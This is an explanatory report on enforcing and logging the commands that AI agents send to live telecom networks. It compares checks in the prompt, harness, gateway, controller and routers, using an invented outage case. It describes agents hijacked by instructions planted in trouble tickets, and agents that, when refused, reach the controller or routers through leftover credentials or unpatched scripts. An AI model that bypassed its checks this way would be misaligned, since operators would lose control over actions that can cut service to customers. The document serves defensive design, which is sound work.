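# Enforcing and logging what AI agents do in operational systems

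## Agents that act on live networks, and the parties involved

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. In network management, the work of keeping a telephone or data network running, language models first assisted engineers by summarising alarms, searching manuals and suggesting the likely cause of a fault. An operator is the organisation that runs the network, or some other live system, and owes its users the service. Some operators now let agents send commands to the network as well. A wrong command can cut off every customer behind the equipment it reaches, including their emergency calls, whereas a wrong suggestion wastes an engineer's time. Enforcement means that some component can refuse or hold such a command before it takes effect. Logging means keeping a record of the command, preferably one that the party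 under suspicion did not write.

### From advice to commands

When a system only advises, a person decides whether to act on its suggestion and checks the change before and after making it. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. Before a change, staff review the design and evaluate its impact on existing services. Afterwards they make test calls, watch the traffic and check table entries by hand. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that writes internet standards, and it expired in July 2026. However, its authors include staff of China Mobile, Telefónica, China Unicom and Orange, who should know how their employers make changes. An agent with its own access to the network skips these checks unless someone builds them into the path its commands take.

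For decades, engineers have written scripts that, for example, restart a process if an alarm stays on for five minutes. The same alarm produces the same commands, and a colleague can read the whole script before it runs. An agent instead gets a goal, such as "restore service in the north", and the model works out the steps as results come back. Given what looks like the same alarm, it may restart a process one night and reroute traffic the next. An instruction in a trouble ticket, planted or accidental, can also change what the agent does.

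Deutsche Telekom presented this flexibility as the selling point of the network agent it announced with Google Cloud in February 2025, arguing that rule-based automation could not keep up with increasingly complex networks. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), another Internet-Draft, treats the same flexibility as a problem, because existing management practice assumes predictable behaviour and agents act faster than the people overseeing them.

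No rule can list in advance every sequence of steps an agent might try, but a component can use a fixed rule to refuse any single command, because each one reaches the network as the same restart or route change that a script would send. Wu's stronger claim, that fixed rules cannot reliably constrain an agent at all, therefore goes too far, and the draft itself defines control as setting a deterministic boundary before execution. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, a Samsung engineer gives the example of an agent that may modify one particular network slice (a part of the network reserved for one kind of service) or restart one network function. Such an agent can still pick a bad remedy, but the damage stays within the slice or the function.

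### What sits between the model and the network

A device is a piece of network equipment, such as a router or a base station. A network function is software that does one of the network's jobs, such as tracking which phones are connected. Each has a management interface, through which it accepts configuration and commands. Logging in to thousands of devices one at a time is impractical, so large networks use controllers, which are programs that track the state of many devices and send them instructions. For example, TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reported that Verizon is deploying an Ericsson controller across its radio network in the United States, with small add-on programs that tune the network through it. The execution point is the component whose command changes the live system. It is often a controller and sometimes a device's own management interface.

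The model is farthest from the devices and produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the tool "restart function" with the argument "session manager 4". The harness, a program around the model, reads this text, calls the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step. The harness usually also writes the agent log, which records the agent's run.

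The controller accepts requests only from callers that present a credential, such as a password, a key or a signed token. It cannot determine from the credential alone whether a request came from a person, a script or a model. Where the credential is held therefore matters much more than where the model runs. A harness that holds an administrator's credential can do anything an administrator can, and it will carry out any such action the model requests unless something checks the request.

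Without a common convention, every vendor would have to write its own connection between its harness and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a widely used convention for these connections. A tool owner runs an MCP server, which lists each tool with its description and the arguments it expects. The harness connects to the server, shows the list to the model and sends the model's calls back. MCP standardises the form of the call, but whoever runs the server or the systems behind it still decides whether a given agent may change a given route at a given time. Wu points out that the designers of pathways like MCP did not have today's network-management automation in mind.

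### An invented case: the repair at ten past two

For example, an operator that runs a mobile network in one country buys a fault-repair agent from a vendor. A vendor here is any company that supplies or runs the agent, the model, the hosting or the equipment for the operator. The agent vendor runs the harness on its own servers and rents the model from a cloud company. The agent may read alarms and traffic counters, restart network functions, and change routes, which are the paths that traffic takes between sites. The operator owns the controller, which runs in the operator's data centre.

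At 2:10 one morning, data connections in the north of the country start to fail. The harness receives an alarm and passes it to the model. The model requests traffic counters and then the list of recent changes, and diagnoses a stuck session manager, the network function that sets up data connections. It emits a tool call to restart it. The harness sends the call to the controller with the vendor's credential, and the controller issues the restart. Some phones disconnect for a few seconds and reconnect, but the failures continue. The model then requests that the north's traffic be moved onto a second link. This restores service if the link has enough spare capacity. Otherwise, the agent turns a partial fault into a regional outage while the engineer on call is still reading the first alert.

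| Party | What it runs | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The network and the controller | The power to issue and withdraw credentials; the controller's record of commands; the duty to its customers |
| Agent vendor | The harness and the code of the tools | A credential that the controller accepts; the agent log |
| Cloud company | The model | The requests to the model and its replies, for as long as it keeps them; no credential for the network |
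| Equipment maker | Nothing, day to day | The design of the routers and of the controller's software, and so the best knowledge of what a command really does |

Deutsche Telekom designed MINDR, a system of cooperating agents that diagnoses and repairs faults across its whole network, and built it with Google's Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI cloud service, according to *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026). Deutsche Telekom is both the network operator and the agent's designer, so it fills two of the roles in the table.

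Suppose the route change went badly. The operator could have stopped it with a rule in its controller. That makes the controller an enforcement point, a component that can allow, refuse or hold an action before it takes effect. The vendor could also have built an enforcement point into the harness. The cloud company could only have cut off the model, which prevents the agent's next step but doesn't stop a command already sent.

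The harness recorded the model's requests and the responses to them. The controller recorded which command it sent, when, and under which credential. These two records can differ, and only the controller's is outside the vendor's control.

If an agent causes an outage, customers will hold the operator responsible, since it owes them the service. Responsibility among the companies involved is much less clear. Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability would depend on contracts, law and the facts of the incident. Wu adds that a typical agent depends on separate suppliers for the model, hosting, agent framework and tools, which makes responsibility hard to establish by contract or by technical means.

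Settling one of these matters does not settle the others, though it can seem to. An operator with a perfect copy of the agent log may have had no way to refuse the command. If its controller refuses every route change, this outage cannot happen, but the operator still won't know why the agent keeps requesting one. A contract that makes the vendor pay for outages compensates the operator but does not prevent them.

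### How far operators had gone by late 2026

Trade publications differ on whether agents act or only recommend. Fierce Network describes agents moving from recommendations to real-time actions. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, from November 2026, describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and treats execution without people as a longer-term ambition. The operators themselves report that agents do act on live networks within narrow limits, and which description fits depends on the operator and the task.

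Deutsche Telekom gives the most detail. Its RAN Guardian, an agent built with Gemini models, monitors the radio access network (the part that connects phones to the rest of the network) during large events. It went live in Germany in November 2025 and, by the company's count, triggered over 100 remediation actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. According to Geelen, during the Carnival season in February 2026 the agent identified around 130 events, served by 611 mobile sites, and checked all of those sites beforehand. Five sites hit peak load, and the agent adjusted those five. The company also claims that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours. All of this comes from an announcement made with Google Cloud around a trade fair, which doesn't include the number of actions that made matters worse or that engineers had to undo.

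Deutsche Telekom, too, keeps human approval for critical changes, although it wants increasingly autonomous networks, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. In TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, its network strategy chief Ahmed Hafez said that a human team verifies and reviews what agents do, but that the company is happy to let agents decide on most actions. These positions are compatible, but how much agents can do without approval depends on which changes count as critical. Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *MINDR* (2026) is no more specific, stating that agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate". In early 2026 the company planned MINDR's first production releases for later that year.

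Other operators sound more careful. AT&T has automated the analysis of trouble tickets and, in some cases, the repairs, but its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, said handing over entire networks was "years away", according to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*. At TPG Telecom in Australia, agents correlate network data and propose fixes. The manager in charge told iTnews that the company was moving slowly to keep agents within defined boundaries (*TPG Telecom wants customer-triggered AI agents*). TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's STC aims for autonomous operations by 2030.

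*T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) reports that T-Mobile's AI made more than 11,000 capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup. Reuters reports that the company also adjusts antennas automatically when nearby sites go down. Neither report describes a language model choosing the steps. Self-tuning networks predate language models, and an operator's long experience with them is weak evidence about an agent that can assemble a new sequence of commands.

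### What researchers have tested

Announcements can establish that agents act. For evidence on whether they act safely, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed the research on language models in network and IT operations. They divide the tools that an agent may use into tools that read, tools that propose a change and tools that execute one:

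$$T_k = T_k^{\text{read}} \cup T_k^{\text{propose}} \cup T_k^{\text{execute}}$$

Here *k* is the agent's level on a four-level scale of autonomy. A copilot retrieves and summarises. An analyst also diagnoses but changes nothing. A planner-executor drafts changes and may apply a limited set of approved ones; the fault-repair agent in the invented case belongs here. A closed-loop controller continuously detects faults, repairs them and checks its own repairs, within a narrow range of actions. Bilal and colleagues place the important threshold where an agent has at least one execute tool. From there on, they treat verification, rollback (undoing a change) and audit as binding conditions.

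Their search produced 4,886 records, and they kept 185 as evidence. Only 28 of these evaluate a language-model component on an operations task, and 13 of those 28 are systems that run an agent within an operational workflow. The 13 systems are spread very unevenly over the ladder.

| Rung | Systems | Evaluated in production or on an operational case |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (read-only) | 1 | 1 |
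| Analyst | 7 | 5 |
| Planner-executor (limited write access) | 5 | 1 |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight read-only systems had contact with real operations, compared with one of the five that had some write access. Researchers evaluated the other four systems with write access in controlled settings such as testbeds and sandboxes. No evaluation covered the complete chain from a proposal through an independent check and execution to rollback. Bilal and colleagues call this pattern a capability-assurance gap, meaning that the evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much thinner for changing configuration.

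Thirteen systems are too few to support rates of any kind, and the survey describes its finding as a qualitative synthesis. It had no second person coding the records independently and no protocol registered in advance. It also notes that companies describe some of their deployed systems only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. The gap is therefore in public evidence, and an operator may have tested its agent's rollback thoroughly without reporting it.

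That charitable reading probably doesn't hold for most of the industry. In a survey by TM Forum, a telecom industry body, and IBM, 72% of communication service providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy and 14% could produce evidence for it, TelecomTV reported. The question concerned AI in general, not agents with write access, and TM Forum has an interest in the answer because it launched a certification for trustworthy AI in October 2026. Still, the wording of the question is unlikely to explain a 58-point difference. An operator buying a fault-repair agent should expect good diagnosis figures from the vendor, and should ask separately what happened in tests when the agent changed a route and someone had to reverse the change.

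## Choosing where an agent's action can be stopped

The second command in the invented case is dangerous because it moves the north's traffic onto a link that may be too small for it. The agent might call the tool "change route" with the arguments "north" and "link B". The harness passes the call to the controller, which turns it into new settings for a dozen routers, and each router applies its share.

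The operator could try to stop this action in the model's prompt, in the harness, at a gateway (an enforcement point outside the agent, through which its tool calls must pass), in the controller, or on the routers. The request loses context between the prompt, where it appears as one step in repairing a fault alongside the alarm and the trouble ticket, and the router, where it is only a new value in one field, sent by some account. But an agent has far fewer ways around a check on the router than around one near the model.

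### The reference-monitor test

A reference monitor is a component that checks access to a protected resource against a policy. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have judged such checks by three conditions. The monitor must run on every access, the programs it restrains must be unable to alter it or switch it off, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

Textbooks call the first condition complete mediation. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply it to each tool call. A credential issued when the agent starts up covers every later call, including ones nobody anticipated, so they want an authorization decision each time the agent tries to read or change something outside the model. In their view, a valid credential doesn't establish that a particular route change is within what the operator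 delegated.

The test comes from operating systems, and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that it carries over well to AI agents. They treat the model the way an operating system treats a user, never trusting it to behave, and they want protection that holds even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. This precaution makes sense even for a repair agent from a reputable vendor, because the trouble tickets it reads may contain planted instructions.

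A component can meet all three conditions and still fail to prevent the outage. If the policy permits the agent to change any route, even a perfect reference monitor will allow the change.

### Instructions in the prompt

The vendor can write "never move traffic onto a link that is nearly full" into the prompt. This takes almost no effort and adds no component that can break. The model also has the most context at this point. If the ticket mentions that engineers are working on link B tonight, the model may take that into account, which no fixed rule applied later will do.

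However, an instruction in a prompt only makes a bad request less likely and cannot block it. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source agents that people run on their own machines, and found that the text files that shape each agent's behaviour only guide the model. Later text can override these files, including any security guidance they contain. The model receives both the instruction and the sentence planted in the ticket as text.

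Prompt instructions fail every part of the reference-monitor test. No code runs to enforce an instruction the model ignores, an attacker who can write into a ticket the agent reads can counter it, and nobody can verify by inspection which of two conflicting sentences a large model will follow. Prompt instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests the real checks have to catch.

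### A check inside the harness

The harness is the first place where ordinary code handles the request. It already has to parse the tool call, so a few more lines can check the tool and its arguments against a rule. The check can also use the whole conversation. If the harness refuses the call, it can return the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

A check in the harness is exposed to whatever else runs there. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the model's output, the tools, the memory and the file access usually share one trust domain, so nothing isolates the others if one is compromised. All four agents enforced file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text. For example, a malicious add-on could change where the computer looks for its programs, so that the harness approves a trusted tool by name but a different program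 runs.

Those four are personal assistants with third-party add-ons, and a vendor's network agent presumably has stronger separation. But weak separation is common. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of harness projects, found that 17% of the projects run tools directly on the host machine with no sandbox, and another 45% only start tools as separate processes. About 31% use containers, which restrict the files and network connections a tool can reach.

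#### What the Aegis tests measured

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check of this kind. Its system, Aegis, patches the libraries that the harness uses to call the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server program and suspends the agent until the server responds.

The server first extracts all text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, because attackers hide commands deep inside structured data. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known techniques, such as database commands inserted into a search field, and then applies any policies the deployer has written. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review, in which case the agent waits up to five minutes.

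*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses Aegis to argue that checking every call before execution is practical. They report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 benign calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The paper shares authors with the Aegis paper, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built.

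The delay is a minor concern for operators. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to answer, while Yuan and colleagues found that 99% of checks finished within about 23 milliseconds. They measured this on a local deployment, so using a server in another city would add network travel time. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable check that the author's own company develops. At that speed, a repair with forty tool calls would take about two seconds longer.

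Blocking 48 out of 48 sounds conclusive, but a check with a real miss rate can also have a clean run of 48. If it misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 48 times. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual cut-off, gives the largest miss rate that the result still allows:

$$(1-p)^{48} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.06$$

So Aegis could still miss roughly one attack in seventeen. Even this bound assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Yuan and colleagues based their test attacks on documented techniques, which the filter's patterns are also designed to match, and they say that unfamiliar variants may get through. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts several layers of tool checks into an operating system's kernel, reports that its pattern filter alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. This result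 doesn't correct the Aegis figure, because the filter and test set are different, but it suggests that a pattern filter's score depends heavily on who picks the attacks.

If the repair agent makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day, Aegis's 1.2% false-alarm rate means it would wrongly stop about 24 of them, or one an hour. That rate comes from only six false alarms in 500 calls, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 52 a day. All six were database queries that contained an innocent "or". A network agent may never send such a query, so Aegis might do much better there, or some other pattern might wrongly match ordinary router settings. Nobody has published Aegis's false-alarm rate for a network agent. Another checker, Agent-Sentry, looks more disruptive. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it stopped 94.3% of successful injections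 and let 95.1% of benign runs through, so about one harmless run in twenty failed.

The 48 attacks provide almost no evidence about whether Aegis would stop the route change. Yuan and colleagues classify them as database injections (11), prompt injections (11), shell commands (8), attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder (7), sensitive files (6), deeply nested payloads (3) and data theft (2). Nian and colleagues also mention "unauthorized tool use", but Yuan and colleagues' breakdown has no such category. "Change route, north, link B" uses a permitted tool with well-formed arguments, and no pattern for suspicious text will match it. An operator could write a policy that refuses it, and Aegis would apply that policy, but the published tests don't show how well such policies work.

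The other gap is that Aegis checks calls in a separate program but receives them only through the patched libraries inside the agent's own software. Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude calls made outside those libraries. If the vendor's harness contains an old helper script that opens its own connection to the controller, the script's commands never reach Aegis. Anyone who can edit the harness can also remove the patch. Aegis does reasonably well on the requirement that a check be small enough to verify, since a reviewer can read its 22 patterns and page of policies. It fails the requirement that the check be unavoidable, and it meets the requirement for tamper resistance only if one trusts everything else in the harness.

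#### Enforcement in protected memory

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) moves the check to where the agent cannot reach it. The paper's system, Omega, runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose processor encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company cannot read or alter it. There, the processor enforces several privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, and an orchestrator, which holds the policies and decides whether to allow each operation, runs one level below. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, each agent in its own sandbox, and the hardware prevents them from accessing the orchestrator's memory.

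When an agent under Omega calls a tool, the orchestrator intercepts the call, checks it against the policy, and forwards or refuses it. Even if a planted instruction takes over the model completely, the policy code does not change. The machine can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software it has loaded. An operator could use this to check that a vendor's server runs the agreed enforcement code before giving it a credential.

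Omega resists tampering much better than Aegis does. It is also harder to bypass, because the orchestrator controls the agent's connections to the outside. But it needs particular AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Bodea and colleagues found that starting a separate protected machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds, so they put many agents into one. A reviewer must also trust the code for the monitor, the orchestrator and the handling of storage and graphics chips, which is much more than a page of rules.

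Bodea and colleagues do not consider physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) or denial of service. They also assume that a component that passes its initial check continues to behave as expected. They report that Omega's policies prevented a range of attacks in a benchmark for agents that use MCP. Their work concerns agents in the cloud, not agents that configure routers. Protected memory also does not correct flaws in a policy. If the policy lets the agent change routes, Omega forwards a bad route change unaltered.

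### A gateway in front of the controller

A gateway moves the decision whether to allow an action outside the agent's software. The harness sends "change route, north, link B" to the gateway, which checks the request and passes it to the controller if it is allowed.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the best description of what such a gateway should check, though it comes from a neighbouring field. It covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and resizes software across many machines. An agent may need the "scale" tool to run more copies of a busy service, but the same tool with the argument 0 shuts the service down. A list of permitted tools would allow both calls or block both, so the proposed gateway sends each call to a separate policy program, along with the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the arguments and the kind of session.

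Similarly, a "change route" call can be a useful repair or cause a regional outage, depending on its second argument and the time of day. A gateway can also require a purpose for each call, such as an incident number attached by the harness. That number comes unverified from the vendor's software, but the gateway can look it up in the operator's own alarm system and refuse a northern route change when no fault is open in the north.

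*Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds two more functions that suit networks. The gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves it, so it can detect later changes. It also limits how many calls an agent can make in a period, which catches an agent stuck in a loop of restarts. Rate limits are only a crude way to control the combined effect of many calls, and Surapani and colleagues count limits on that effect among the main unsolved gaps. Ten individually acceptable route changes can together fill link B, and a gateway that checks each call separately will approve all ten.

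The gateway should add about as much delay as the separate checks above, in the tens of milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that the operator has another service to keep running at all hours. The operator also has to decide beforehand whether calls pass unchecked or stop when the gateway is unreachable. Letting them pass gives an attacker a reason to take the gateway down, while stopping them disables the repair agent during an outage, possibly the same one that cut off the gateway. For an agent with write access, stopping is the better default because engineers can still log in and do the repair by hand.

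#### The second way in

All this assumes that calls go through the gateway. Suppose the operator installs a gateway but leaves the controller's credential in the vendor's harness. A well-behaved agent sends its calls through the gateway, and the dashboards show no problems. But an agent that follows a planted instruction, or finds a faster helper script, calls the controller directly, and the controller executes the call because the credential is valid.

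An agent can get around a refusal without malice or even a plan. A model that is refused one action will try others, because doing so is what makes it useful for repairs. If one of its tools can run arbitrary commands, and a router's password is in a file on the same machine, logging in to the router is one of the alternatives it can try. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes, which only work if every relevant effect passes through them.

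So the operator has to remove the other routes. It gives the gateway a new credential for the controller and revokes the harness's. It sets the controller to accept the agent's kind of request only from the gateway, and adds a network filter that blocks connections from the harness to the routers' management interfaces. An auditor can test this in an afternoon by trying to reach the controller and a few routers from the harness's machine, using every credential found there, and confirming that each attempt fails.

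Moving the credential to the gateway gives the gateway authority that the agent lacks, and the gateway might use it on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, if three agents share a gateway that contacts the controller with one powerful account, a mistake in the gateway could let an agent bought for reading alarms change routes. Using a separate account for each agent limits the damage.

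A gateway meets the first condition of the test only when all other routes are closed, and its other merits hardly matter until then. Once those routes are closed, it also meets the second condition, and it can meet the third if its rules stay short.

### The network controller

The controller receives a request from an account without the reason for it. But it has the current state of the network, which the harness and the gateway usually lack. If the north carries 60 gigabits per second tonight and link B has 40 to spare, the controller can compare the two numbers and refuse. Reading the model's reasoning would not replace that comparison, because the model may have requested its traffic counters before the evening's video traffic died down or before another link failed.

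It can also refuse actions that the agent's account doesn't permit. For example, an agent that may restart two kinds of network function and change the northern routes gets an account with only those permissions. A request to change a southern route then fails, regardless of what the prompt, the ticket or the gateway contained.

Stopping actions at the controller often takes the operator little work at first, because the controller is already in place and probably has accounts and roles. A capacity check takes more work, because someone has to build it, keep it correct and decide what margin to leave. That decision belongs with the rules for a change. The operator may also depend on the equipment maker for the check.

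A common mistake is to give the agent an administrator account that other programs also use, which prevents the controller from applying a rule to the agent alone. A controller can also only block actions that go through it. If engineers or scripts can still log in to routers directly, anyone who obtains their credentials can bypass the controller. A controller also does badly on the third condition of the test, because it is such a large program that nobody will verify all of it. The operator can at least keep the part that decides on the agent's requests small and separate.

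### The device's own access control

A router is the last place where an agent's change to its settings can be stopped. If the router rejects the change, it doesn't happen. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018), published by the internet's standards body as RFC 8341, sets out the standard rules for how a device decides on requests that arrive through NETCONF or RESTCONF, two protocols that programs use to read and change settings.

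The router arranges its settings as a tree. Each rule specifies a group of accounts, a place in the tree or an operation, a kind of access, and whether to permit that access. For the route change, the router first checks whether the account may use the "edit configuration" operation, then whether it may alter each setting that the edit would change. For each decision, the router goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

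If no rule matches, the router checks for a warning tag that the designer of the settings may have attached, then falls back on three defaults.

| Access | Default | A new agent account with no rules of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Permit | Can read settings and state, except what the designer tagged as protected |
| Write | Deny | Cannot change any setting |
| Execute | Permit | Can run the device's operations, except tagged ones, deleting a stored configuration, and ending another user's session |

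Of these defaults, the one for writes is reassuring because the agent's route change fails until an engineer writes a rule allowing it. YumaWorks' *Access Control*, a manual for software that implements the standard, recommends against changing this default.

A restart is often an operation rather than a change of settings, so the execute default applies to it. If the session manager follows this standard and its designer forgot the tag, an account that nobody has configured can restart it. In the invented case, the restart at 2:10 would go through, but the route change would be blocked. An operator could switch the execute default to deny, but this affects every account on the device. It is less disruptive to give the agent's group its own rule list that permits the few allowed actions first and then denies everything else.

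Read access is also risky, because a configuration can contain keys and addresses that help someone find a second way in. If the operator restricts reading, the router omits what the account may not see without reporting an error. A person who knows the network will notice that half the routes are missing, but a model may treat them as nonexistent and "repair" the configuration.

The router receives the exact new value, but the standard's rules can only refer to locations in the tree. A rule can let the agent change the next hop of the northern routes, but it can't restrict the change to link B or require that link B be under 70% full. Some settings also exclude each other, so creating one automatically removes the other, and the standard doesn't check whether the account has permission to remove it. An engineer who permits a harmless-looking setting may therefore overlook that this also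 lets the agent delete another.

Bierman and Bjorklund also provide two ways to turn the checks off in case a rule locks everyone out. One switch disables them for all requests, and a recovery session, where the device supports it, bypasses them. Built-in accounts can have nearly the same effect. In IP Infusion's *NetConf Access Control Model User Guide*, a manual for network equipment software, the default administrator accounts belong to a group with full permissions, so an agent that logs in as one of these is permitted to do anything even when the checks are on.

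#### Commands typed at the prompt

Many routers also have a command line, but RFC 8341 covers only NETCONF and RESTCONF, so an agent that opens a command-line session bypasses all the rules just described. The usual control there is TACACS+, whose current specification is the IETF's RFC 8907. In an earlier draft of the specification, Dahm says TACACS+ is mainly used today for device administration, which means checking who logs in, authorizing operations centrally and keeping a record of them.

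When command authorization is on, the router sends each command to a central server for approval before running it. This lets the operator keep one set of rules for thousands of devices. The server receives the account and the command with its arguments, so its rules can be finer in this respect than those of RFC 8341. The server doesn't receive the command's purpose, however, and it evaluates each command separately.

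TACACS+ typically fails to stop an agent's commands in two ways. First, an operator may use it for logins and records but not for command authorization, so a logged-in agent can run any command its privilege level allows. Second, the server is elsewhere on the network, and a router can lose contact with it, as happens in the fault at 2:10. The router must then refuse all commands or fall back on local accounts, and operators generally set up some fallback so that engineers can still use the router when they most need it. An agent should not have an account that works during the fallback.

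Both device mechanisms are limited when the agent works through a controller, as in the invented case. The router receives the request from the controller, under the controller's account, which must be able to change nearly everything. If the controller uses the same account for all requests, the router cannot apply a special rule to the agent's. Device rules are therefore a weak filter on what the agent does through the controller, but a strong one if it tries to bypass the controller, because a well-configured router has no account for the agent.

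Of the places where an agent's action can be stopped, the device comes closest to meeting the reference-monitor requirement that checks be unavoidable, provided that someone has closed or controlled each of its management interfaces. The rules are settings on the router, so only an account with write access to them can tamper with them, and it can do so easily. The decision procedure in RFC 8341 is about a dozen steps long, so anyone can check it by reading it, but the router software around it is much larger.

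### Two checks for the fault-repair agent

| Point | Sees | Can refuse | Cost | Typical failure | Reference-monitor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Goal, alarms, tickets | Nothing | Almost none | Later text overrides it | Fails all three conditions |
| Harness | Conversation, tool, arguments | Any call it handles | Milliseconds | Calls outside the patched code; edits to the harness | Small, but avoidable; Omega's design is much harder to tamper with |
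| Gateway | Tool, arguments, stated purpose | Any call sent to it | Tens of milliseconds; one more service to keep running | A credential that leads around it | Passes if no other route exists and the rules stay short |
| Controller | Account, request, state of the network | Requests by account, region or capacity | Building and maintaining the checks | Shared administrator account | Hard to avoid, too large to verify whole |
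| Device | Account, exact change | Changes by place in the settings, or single commands | Rules on every device | Built-in accounts; the controller's broad account | Hardest to avoid; rules easy to verify |

In the invented case, the operator should check the agent's actions at both the gateway and the controller, and set up the routers to accept changes only from the controller and a few named engineers. If it can add only one check at first, it should add the one in the controller. An account with narrow permissions and a capacity check there would have prevented this outage. Neither depends on the vendor's software, and both keep working if the agent reaches the controller another way, as long as the agent has no other account.

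The gateway can check things the controller cannot. At 2:12, link B may have room and the account may cover the north, but the change may still be wrong because no fault is open there and the agent is following a planted ticket. The controller would accept this change, but a gateway that looks up the incident would reject it. The controller can also catch problems the gateway misses, because it works from more recent numbers. For example, the gateway may approve a change when link B is half empty, and the link may fill up before the controller acts.

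A second check helps only to the extent that it catches harmful calls the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 6% of harmful calls, the upper bound from the Aegis tests. If the misses are independent, about 0.4% of harmful calls (0.06 × 0.06) get past both checks. If the operator has copied one set of rules into both places, both checks miss the same calls and the rate stays at 6%. The real figure will lie between the two, which is a reason to have the gateway check purpose and the controller check capacity, rather than have each check both.

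A small experiment points the same way. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested defences for agents on scientific computing clusters, using a different system also called AEGIS. Monitoring outgoing data, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of four attacks, and analysing each agent separately caught none. The combined system caught all four. Its developers ran the test themselves, and four attacks are very few, but the reasons for the misses are still informative. The file audit could not detect attacks that used only the network, and the data monitor could not inspect encrypted traffic to approved services, so making either check stricter would not have helped.

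Wrongly stopped calls also add up. Two pattern filters with unrelated false alarms at the Aegis rate would wrongly stop about 48 of the agent's 2,000 daily calls, compared with 24 for one filter. An engineer who has to release two calls an hour all night will soon release them without reading them. Looking up the incident number and comparing two capacity figures should go wrong far less often than searching for suspicious text, but the operator will only know after running both checks for a few weeks in a mode that records what they would have stopped without stopping anything.

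## Deciding who runs the execution point

A capacity check in the controller protects the operator only while the operator decides what the check blocks. If a vendor runs the controller, one of its engineers can raise the limit on link B from 70% to 95% full, and the operator may not find out until the evening's traffic arrives. An operator can divide the work with its suppliers in four main ways, and the choice determines who could have stopped the route change in the invented case.

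### Four ways to divide the work

When the operator runs both the agent and the controller, its own staff issue the credentials, write the rules and choose the tools. They can stop the agent by ending a program on their own machines. They may not control the model, because an operator that rents its model depends on a company that can replace or withdraw it. In Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers*, Louis Powell of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, argues that an operator with its own fine-tuned model is less likely to lose access suddenly. Powell is also promoting a GSMA programme that helps operators build such models.

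A vendor's agent can instead act through the operator's gateway. The fault-repair agent works this way once the operator has moved the controller's credential out of the vendor's harness, leaving the vendor with only a key to the gateway. The operator writes the rules in the gateway and the controller, while the vendor writes the prompt and can change the model, the harness or the tools' code at any time. The gateway will detect a changed tool description, but not a new model calling the same tools. Either company can stop the agent. If the operator refuses the agent's calls, the program may keep running on the vendor's servers, but it can no longer affect the network.

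Verizon's plans for its Ericsson controller come close to this. TelecomTV reports that some of the add-on programs will come from Verizon's developers and others from Ericsson. Ericsson's programs may not use a language model to choose their steps, but they are also supplier code that requests changes on an operator's network.

Under a managed service, the vendor runs the agent and the controller. It holds the controller's accounts on the routers and enters the rules, perhaps following a policy document from the operator. It can also change the model, the tools and the controller's software. To stop the agent, the operator has to phone the vendor, unless it has planned ahead and kept its own administrator account on each router, which it can do because it owns them. It can then use those accounts to delete the controller's account, but this also stops all other automated management of the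 network.

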